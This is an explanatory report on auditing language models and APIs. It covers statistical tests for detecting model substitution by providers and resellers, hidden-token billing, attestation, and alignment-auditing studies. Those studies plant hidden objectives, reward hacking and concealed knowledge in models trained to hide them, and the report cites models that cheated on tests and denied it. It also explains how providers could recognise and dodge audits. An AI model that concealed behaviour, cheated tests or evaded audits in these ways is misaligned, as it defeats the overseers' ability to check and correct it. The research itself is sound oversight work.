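GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the Pile, and the estimate broadly agrees with the Pile's contents, which is a useful check on the method. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1% English, which fits OpenAI's statement that it had filtered out other languages. They estimated that 39% of the text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and 46.6% for Mistral NeMo's.

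These estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that the original LLaMA's training data was 4.5% books and 82% web crawls, but the estimates for its tokenizer are 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different sample, with more books because books use more standard vocabulary. The method may instead have confused books with other English text, though an error this large would be surprising given its accuracy in the tests. In either case, an auditor who used the tokenizer estimates to describe LLaMA's training data would have been badly wrong.

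Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so its merge list reveals nothing about what OpenAI added to the training data for GPT-3. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so only the last 27,744 are evidence of Meta's own choices. Those came mainly from text in languages other than English (48.5%) and code (30.2%), which suggests that Meta wanted to extend an existing tokenizer to more languages. A developer can prevent this analysis by keeping the merge list private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

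## Checking which model an API serves and what it bills

An audit of a named model is worth little if a different model produced the answers. An API provider can save money by running a cheaper model under the same name, and customers see only the replies. Customers also have to trust the provider's count of the tokens they pay for, including tokens they never see.

A provider can easily cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The quantized model runs on less hardware, but rounding the parameters changes its answers slightly. A provider could also serve a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned copy, or the right model with an extra system prompt. Providers sometimes make substitutions for innocent reasons. *Are You Getting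 What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a busy provider that sends requests to a less heavily used variant.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether an API serves the advertised model. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

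They measure the distance between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two answers. The kernel that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ are two from the API, then

MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

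The first two terms measure how similar the answers are within each set, and the third measures how similar they are across sets. If the same model produced both sets, the three averages should be about equal, so the MMD should be close to zero.

Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat", and the API answers with "a cat sat", "a cat slept" and "a dog sat". Within each set, the three pairs of answers share the same word in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. The nine pairs that take one answer from each set have 9 matches, an average of 1. The MMD is 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 1 = 1.33.

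To find out whether 1.33 is large, the auditor mixes the six answers together, divides them into two new sets of three and recalculates the MMD. There are ten possible divisions, and the real one gives the highest MMD, so the p-value is 1/10, which is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues used about 250 answers from each side, ten for each of 25 prompts.

With that many answers and a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It had much less power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always distinguished models from different families, but detected a swap between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

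In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, all serving the 8B or 70B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights: all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's, one of Fireworks' and one of Replicate's. Each audit cost less than $1.

The significance level was 1%, so if every provider had served the right weights, the expected number of failures among the 31 endpoints would have been about 0.3. Eleven failed, which is far too many to be chance. The rules also favoured the providers, since an endpoint failed only if, in at least half of ten repetitions, its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model.

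Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the work before publication. Together was one of only two providers that disclosed changes of this kind, in its case quantization, so a pass may mean only that a change was too small to detect.

### A test that looks like ordinary traffic

Because Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt many times, a provider could recognise the audit and answer those requests with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a method that sends each prompt only once:

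1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and send each to the API once.
2. Run a trusted copy of the model 100 times on each prompt.
3. Score every answer by how unusual it would be for the trusted copy. At each position, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
4. For each prompt, find where the API's score falls among the 100 scores from the trusted copy. If it is higher than 63 of them and equal to four, pick a random number between 0.63 and 0.67.
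5. Test whether the resulting 100 positions are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the genuine model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. If it serves a compressed model that picks improbable tokens too often, its answers' positions will cluster near 1.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n positions sorted from lowest (r₁) to highest (rₙ), it is

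ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

With four prompts, perfectly even positions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a value of 0.02, while positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. The auditor rejects the endpoint if positions drawn uniformly at random would give a value at least as high as the observed one less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues simulated dishonest providers that replaced from none to all of their traffic. The table gives the average chance of detection over that range, with 100 API calls per test.

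| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden prompt that disables its safeguards | 89% to 90% | 77% to 80% |

Both tests have a 5% false positive rate, so a 5% detection rate is no better than chance. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit compression, which may be the most tempting substitution for a provider because it halves the memory needed and barely harms the answers.

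The 100 calls, each limited to 30 tokens, cost very little, but the auditor also needs suitable hardware to generate 10,000 answers on the trusted copy. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the method against a provider that knows how it works. They suggest that such a provider could identify the prompts likely to produce unusual scores and send only those to the genuine model.

### Where text alone fails

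Cai and colleagues tested several text-only methods against providers that try to avoid detection. They first trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit version, using 10,000 examples of each. Accuracy was between 48% and 52% for all four models tested, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and to tell larger and smaller models in the same series apart with about 80%.

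Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. Models often gave their family name and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were reliable. A provider can also add a system prompt telling the model to claim another identity. This usually fooled the auditor, although one model occasionally replied that Mistral AI, not Meta, had trained it.

The MMD test had less than 20% power to detect 8-bit compression of the smaller models, even when every answer came from the compressed model. This is well below the median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported across a set of changes that also included watermarking and 4-bit compression. The test worked better on larger models, but lost power when the provider mixed in answers from the genuine model.

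Mixing is hard to detect because the expected MMD is proportional to the square of the share of answers replaced. If a provider replaces a random 20% of its answers, the expected MMD is only 4% of what it would be with full replacement. The provider also saves much less money than it would by replacing every answer.

A provider that can recognise audits can pass them and still save money by serving a cheaper model to everyone else. Its software can compare each request with a list of public benchmark questions and other likely test prompts, and send only the matches to the advertised model. (Some models can also recognise tests themselves, which is a separate problem.) The provider could even store the advertised model's answers in advance. High benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that ordinary customers get the advertised model. Fresh prompts that resemble normal use are harder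 to filter.

Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities are a stronger basis for verification than text. However, four of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not return them. Even with log-probabilities, the auditor can't require an exact match, because identical weights can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware.

### Closed models and the edge of their knowledge

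Nobody outside the developer can run a trusted copy of Claude or GPT, so an auditor can only compare one endpoint with another, or the same endpoint on two dates. Comparing endpoints can show that a reseller (a company that buys access to a closed model and sells it on) is serving a different model, but it can't detect changes the developer makes to its own model, because the official endpoint is the reference. Comparing the official endpoint on two dates can show that the model changed, but not what the developer changed or why.

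*KBF*, short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint" (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), checks which model a reseller serves by asking for obscure facts. Most models know common facts, so the questions must be obscure enough that different models often give different answers, but not so obscure that the same model's answer changes each time.

Even wrong answers can help identify a model. One that always gives the same wrong boiling point for a chemical is easy to recognise. Li's test for common ancestry relies on similar errors, but KBF only checks whether an endpoint matches one reference.

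The auditor first has the official endpoint generate facts with numerical answers in 15 fields, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and the release years of programming languages. The auditor turns each fact into a question, asks it several times with different settings, and keeps it only if the answers match. Usually, the auditor also puts the questions to a cheap model and drops those that it and the official model answer the same way.

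Next, the auditor asks the official endpoint the remaining questions again and measures how often the new answers contradict the earlier ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened on three of 224 questions (1.3%). The true rate could be higher, so KBF uses the upper 99% confidence bound, which is about 4.4%.

Finally, the auditor asks the reseller the same questions and counts the mismatches. At a mismatch rate of 4.4%, a genuine endpoint would give about ten mismatches in 224 answers. The chance of 16 or more would be less than 5%, so an endpoint with at least 16 mismatches fails.

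Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial models, using each in turn as the reference. They counted only swaps for a model in the same or a lower price class, since a reseller gains nothing by serving a more expensive one. KBF caught all 155 of these swaps. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine endpoints, or in 28 more in September 2026, but 44 tests are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 7%. The 155 swaps were all between differently named models, so they don't show whether KBF can detect a compressed copy of the right model.

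Creating questions for six expensive models cost $7.07 in total. After that, a single audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra.

KBF can also detect resellers that swap in another model for only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it caught 95% of resellers that sent at least a certain share of requests to a budget model. That minimum share ranged from 15% to 34%, depending on the models involved, and from 22% to 55% when the substitute was in the same class as the original.

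Fang and colleagues then compared KBF with four other methods on endpoints with different system prompts, temperatures and added documents. LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. ZeroPrint measures how much a model's answers change when the prompt changes slightly, and IRIS tests for biases in a model's supposedly random choices.

| Method | False alarms on genuine endpoints | Substitutions caught |
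| --- | --- | --- |
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| Model equality testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to model equality testing, which is meant to detect any change in the distribution of answers, including one caused by a new system prompt or temperature. But those 29 alarms would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a reseller swapped the model.

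*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) presents a similar test for resellers that also tries to identify the model actually answering and estimate the share of requests it handles. The main trial covers 16 models from ten families.

### What the resellers served

Fang and colleagues audited 11 resellers, which they don't name, and published detailed results for 28 endpoints on six of them. Seven endpoints failed.

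| Endpoint | Mismatches | Official endpoint's own mismatches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform 5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.9% | 4.3% |
| Platform 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 1.3% |
| Platform 1, Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| Platform 2, GLM-4.7 | 17.4% | 4.6% |
| Platform 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4% | 1.3% |
| Platform 11, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| Platform 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

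At a 5% significance level, up to 1.4 of 28 genuine endpoints would be expected to fail by chance. Fang and colleagues mark the last two results as close to the threshold, so one or both could be false alarms. Platform 5's results are much harder to attribute to chance. In a separate experiment with four models, when one model answered another's questions, between 21% and 56% of its answers were mismatches. Platform 5's mismatch rates are well within that range.

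None of the endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash failed. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most expensive of the six models behind these 28 endpoints, so resellers had the most to gain by replacing it. Seven resellers offered Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed at five of them, and the more expensive version failed at one.

These audits assume that the official endpoint serves the model it advertises. Fang and colleagues collected their reference answers for Opus 4.6 from Amazon Bedrock, through OpenRouter, and could not independently check what Bedrock was running.

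*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used LLMmap and model equality testing to examine what it calls shadow APIs. At one provider, both methods found signs that the models served differed from the official versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods raised many false alarms in Fang and colleagues' trial when the settings changed. Passing the equality test also doesn't certify an endpoint as genuine, according to the paper.

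### Differences that are not fraud

Auditors often can't tell from a failed test what the provider did. Gao and colleagues asked every provider for a temperature of 1, which should produce varied answers. In their published examples, the reference model continued a text about a book of interviews in three quite different ways, while all three of Perplexity's answers gave the same publisher and year. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the original model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but Perplexity could have been running the right weights and ignoring the requested temperature.

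A missing space can make an endpoint fail an audit. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test rejected it in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in only 19%. Hugging Face was removing the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

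Differences in hardware had less effect in their experiments. They ran three models on two types of Nvidia processor, and the rank-based test rejected the copy on the second type in 6% to 9% of trials, not far above the expected 5%. The test rejected Llama 3.2 3B from the providers Nebius and Novita in more than 96% of trials, so different processors are unlikely to explain those failures.

A real difference between an endpoint and the reference model may not matter to the customer. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (an R-squared of 0.39) between an endpoint's distance from the reference and the change in its accuracy. Someone who buys an API to write code may care more about accuracy than about an exact match, but a researcher who publishes results about "Llama 3" needs the right model.

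An auditor should therefore repeat the test with matched settings, check the formatting, and ask the provider what it changed before accusing it. In 2024, only two of the nine providers Gao and colleagues tested, Fireworks and Together, disclosed any optimisation that alters answers. Undisclosed compression isn't necessarily fraud, but customers who don't know about it can't decide whether the lower quality is worth the price.

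### Tokens that customers pay for but cannot see

Providers usually hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary, but they charge for every reasoning token. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation that these tokens "are billed as output tokens" and gives an example of a request that used 2,624 of them.

Overcharges from inflated token counts can be large. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. It cites a single run of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI benchmark that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. If the count had been 5% too high, about $3,200 of that would have been an overcharge.

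Customers can't count tokens in text they haven't received, and they can't tell from a summary how long the original was. Even the full text might not be enough to determine the token count, because a tokenizer can represent the same string in several ways. For example, "Semiconductor" might be one token or two, and the customer can't see which the model produced.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for increasing hidden tokens without necessarily improving the answer. In the simplest form, the provider overstates the token count. A provider could also pad the reasoning with worthless text, in which case the count would be accurate but the customer would still pay too much. An audit therefore has to check both the number of tokens and whether they contributed to the answer.

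CoIn (short for "counting the invisible") does this without revealing the full reasoning. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. The provider uses software chosen by the auditor to turn each reasoning token, together with its surrounding block of text, into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The provider then hashes each embedding, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, the root, is left. It gives the root to the auditor.

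The customer then picks some tokens at random. For each one, the provider supplies the embedding and the other hashes needed to recompute the root. If the recomputed root matches, the embedding was in the list when the provider submitted it. For the request with 2,624 reasoning tokens, the provider would pad the list to 4,096 entries, the next power of two, and each check would need 12 hashes.

CoIn uses two small neural networks to detect padding. One estimates whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other estimates whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor checks more blocks. If every check fails, the customer can ask the provider to justify the bill by disclosing the reasoning.

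CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake. The researchers created the inflated examples from the output of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, so the results are not evidence that any company overcharges. CoIn requires a trusted auditor and a provider willing to compute the hashes.

*Predictive Auditing* proposes PALACE, which trains a model to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer, then flags bills far from the estimate. It doesn't need the provider to submit embeddings. This could catch gross overcharging, but models may reason at very different lengths before giving the same answer, so the auditor has to accept a wide range of token counts.

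Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider could defeat CoIn, PALACE and a third method, because all three rely on evidence the provider controls. The researchers call instead for secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or a third party that reruns the computation.

### Proof instead of inference

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. It can compute a hash of the software and weights loaded into it, then sign the hash with a key that the chip maker built into the hardware. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. This process is called remote attestation.

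For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the expected hash from the published files and so detect even 8-bit compression. For a closed model, the developer would have to publish the hash. This wouldn't reveal the weights, but customers could confirm that the same model was answering from one day to the next. They still couldn't check the developer's claims about its size or training.

The attestation also has to cover the system prompt and the router as well as the weights. Otherwise, a provider could run the attested model for some requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Software inside the protected area could also count reasoning tokens and sign the total. This would prevent false counts, but it wouldn't stop a developer from training a model to reason for longer than necessary.

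Cryptographers offer a second approach, verifiable computation, which doesn't require trust in a chip maker. The provider commits to a set of weights and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer can verify this without learning the weights. But generating these proofs takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, an image classifier far smaller than any current chatbot. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial, and considered trusted hardware more practical.

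Resellers of closed models don't have the weights, so they can't attest to anything themselves. The developer could instead sign each answer together with the request, the model's name and the token count. A customer could then verify the signature no matter how many resellers had passed the answer along.

All of these methods need the cooperation of the company that runs the model. Cai and colleagues call this the main obstacle to trusted hardware, since providers have to install it and let customers check the results. A provider that secretly serves a cheaper model has a strong incentive to refuse, leaving customers to rely on statistical tests.

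## Looking for hidden behaviour: tests with planted flaws

The audits described so far check a specific fact, such as a model's size or whether its developer used a certain book. Checking whether a model is dangerous is harder, because the dangerous behaviour may be rare and the auditor may not know what form it takes. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for this.

Their first reason is that sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing no failure in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers on average, an auditor who sends 10,000 queries has only a 63% chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance. An auditor who gets 30,000 good answers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million requests a day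 could still fail thousands of times daily.

Even this assumes that the auditor's prompts resemble what customers send. Auditors choose prompts by guessing what might go wrong, so the results depend on their guesses. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor can't test the parts of a system separately. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous answers. If customers see a dangerous answer once in 10,000 queries, the model itself produces one once in 100 queries, and anyone who got past the filter would face that higher rate.

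Finally, querying a model reveals little about why it behaves as it does. The auditor can ask it, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers. More recently, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models often failed to admit trying to cheat when questioned after cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

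With white-box access, auditors can also calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to work towards a failure instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune a model to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models, and the attacks then worked through the commercial APIs. An auditor with only black-box access to a closed model can therefore still benefit from white-box access to an open one.

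### Why researchers plant flaws

Casper and colleagues describe what each kind of access makes possible. But audits of commercial models can't show whether auditors actually find more with better access, because when an auditor finds nothing wrong, nobody outside the developer knows whether there was anything to find.

Researchers therefore build models with known flaws, give them to auditors who don't know what the flaws are, and count how many each method finds. They can also count false alarms if they include some models without planted flaws. In one such exercise, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its own staff's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. The main weakness of these tests is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

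In an exercise published in 2025, researchers mostly from Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting weaknesses in how a model's work is scored instead of doing the work well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The teams had different levels of access, so this result doesn't show how many would have succeeded with queries alone.

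People can't retake the test once they know the answer, so researchers have since replaced them with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent audited the same model using chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internal activity. It found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early theories. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

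### Black-box and white-box tools in AuditBench

One hidden objective in one model is too little evidence for comparing methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different behaviours between them. These include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

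The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations in which an assistant displayed it, and others on invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, with one of two methods. The milder method used conversations with the confessions removed. The stricter one also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

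An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target model and change its system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
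| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefill, writing the user's turn, or plain text completion, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefill, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Plain text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

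In plain text completion, the model continues a passage without the markers that normally separate a user's words from the assistant's, and it may invent what the user says next. Text completion revealed the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, because that model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped find it.

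Overall, the best black-box tools beat all five white-box ones. White-box tools did raise the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions. On models with the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

This is compatible with Casper and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. An auditor with white-box access can also send queries, so more access can't reduce what a perfect auditor would find. AuditBench measures what a fairly weak agent found with particular tools, which it often used badly. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one white-box tool identified patterns connected with programming contests, but the agent kept asking the model general questions about puzzles. The attempt to make models more honest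 backfired because they reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

The prompts also differed, which may explain some of the black-box tools' advantage. Three of the white-box tools examined the model's internal activity on the same 50 general prompts, whereas a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the best black-box tools and could take hints from the agent. A model that favours Anthropic's researchers may show little internal sign of it when no prompt mentions them. But general prompts were enough for some other behaviours. The agent identified one version of a model sceptical of AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with one of these white-box tools and 14 of 16 with another, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone.

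Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With text completion and a helper model, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, probably because this tool led the models to produce similar documents. On models that had learned it from conversations and received the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a commercial model with a real hidden behaviour would resemble.

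Other experiments have favoured white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The kind of flaw probably matters. An auditor can see flattery in a model's answers, but can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model is incapable or pretending to be.

An outsider can't use all of AuditBench's black-box tools on a commercial model either. Chat APIs generally put the customer's text into a conversation format, which rules out plain text completion, and Anthropic withdrew prefill with its Claude 4.6 models. The 35.5% for ordinary chat is so a better guide to what such an agent could do through a typical API. Every model in the test also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a harmless model. Even when an agent with ten guesses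 succeeds, at least nine of them are wrong, unless some repeat each other.

### A blinded test on medical models

A test from November 2026 did include clean models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra audited programs that predict whether a stroke patient will die or become dependent on others. The programs are much smaller and simpler than language models. Each takes 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, and returns a single number.

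Liu and Yang used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes, which gave them eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each:

- One copy underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as patients over a certain age with a certain symptom.
- Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that a dangerous symptom appeared to protect the patient.
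- The third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The models return risk as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The planted error for patient groups was −1.0 on this scale, which lowers a 50% risk to 27%.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and ask for predictions, but couldn't see the models' internal workings or the patients' records. Its prompt described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted them. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules in advance and afterwards checked that Astra hadn't tried to look inside the models during the query-only audits.

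Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models, or 96%. Its three audits of each model always agreed, so 23 of 24 flaws is a more accurate count. The one it missed was the smallest of the reversals. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, it put the planted flaw first in its list of problems.

False alarms were much more common. Astra reported 1,132 problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them, and 655 (60%) failed their test, which required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of the failed reports (412) described a real effect that was too small, and another 79 were true for some patients. The other 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described something Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model.

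Astra was also bad at recognising clean models. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and listed more problems on average for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). A user could filter out many of these false alarms by checking only the first problem in each report against the model. That would have caught the planted flaw in 68 of 72 audits and raised a false alarm in six of the 24 audits of clean models.

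A simple program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. The comparison favours the program, because Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But Astra was also told the three kinds, so the test doesn't show whether Astra would find a problem that nobody had described to it.

Liu and Yang repeated the audit with access to the weights for only two models, neither of which had a planted flaw. The access barely changed how well Astra could describe them. Its simplified versions reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the models' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them. This comparison can't show whether access to the weights helps to find a planted flaw.

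Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), did test this, but on simulated patients. They trained a small network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the affected group in all three audits with the weights and all three without. It raised one false alarm on an unbiased network when it had the weights and none when it didn't. Without the tool, it found the group in two of three attempts from the weights alone, and less precisely. Being able to run calculations mattered more than having the weights, though three audits per condition would reveal only a large difference.

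### What carries over to language models

Auditors can use the same method to test any audit technique on a mixture of flawed and clean models, fixing the scoring rules in advance and checking every reported problem, but the 96% detection rate does not apply to other audits.

An auditor can explore a medical model almost completely. With 25 inputs, there are only 300 pairs of inputs to examine, and the model always gives the same precise number for the same patient. The auditor can therefore change one fact at a time and measure the effect exactly. This is also why the weights added so little: they determine how the model responds to every possible patient, and an auditor who can calculate thousands of responses already knows most of that.

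A language model has no such list of inputs. Its prompts can be about anything, its answers vary between attempts, and someone has to judge whether each answer is bad. AuditBench is therefore the better guide to auditing language models. Its agent succeeded about a third of the time using ordinary chat.

A medical model also can't deliberately hide its flaws. They affect every patient who fits the description, whether or not an auditor is testing the model, while a language model can behave well until it encounters a particular phrase or situation.

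### Detecting concealed knowledge

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether a model that hides what it knows about one subject reveals that it is hiding something when discussing others. They made models conceal what they knew about one of five harmless subjects (athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy) unless the user gave a password. One password was a string of ten random letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so an auditor who tried 1,000 a second would need up to about 4,500 years to find the right one.

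They made a model hide its knowledge either by retraining it, which changes its weights, or by adding a prompt instruction not to discuss the subject. They then asked honest and concealing models to write short stories unrelated to the hidden subject, and trained a small language model to tell the two kinds of story apart.

The detector was right 98% of the time for retrained models but only 63% for models with a hidden instruction, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining had made the models' writing more repetitive and less fluent, which gave the detector an obvious clue. An instruction left the writing almost unchanged. Even when the detector had trained on stories from the model it was testing, it was right at most 73% of the time for models with instructions. Ten computer science students who tried the same task were right 70% of the time for a retrained model and 64% for one with an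 instruction, though they often disagreed about individual stories.

These results were for models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the detector did no better than chance and gave the same verdict for every story. Using a larger detector didn't help. Ashok and colleagues also tested six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Hidden instructions became harder to detect as the models grew, while retraining remained easy to detect at every size.

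They conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. The Llama and Qwen results support this, but the OpenAI models are weaker evidence about size because the company doesn't publish their parameter counts. Finlayson and colleagues' measurements suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo might use only about 7 billion parameters at a time. The trend probably arises because a more capable model can follow an instruction about athletes without it affecting a story about dragons.

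An auditor who asks about many subjects could notice that a model knows nothing about athletes. This method works less well for dangerous knowledge, because an auditor expects a commercial model to refuse questions about weapons and can't tell from a refusal how much it knows. Ashok and colleagues recommend testing the model without any hidden prompt. Outsiders can be sure there isn't one only if they run the weights themselves.

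### Automated searches and public ratings

Random sampling needs about 30,000 queries to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000. A search program that learns which prompts are promising may need far fewer. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) turned auditing into this kind of search. The auditor writes a formula that scores how closely a prompt and its answer match an unwanted behaviour, such as replying in English to a French question, and a program searches for the words that score highest.

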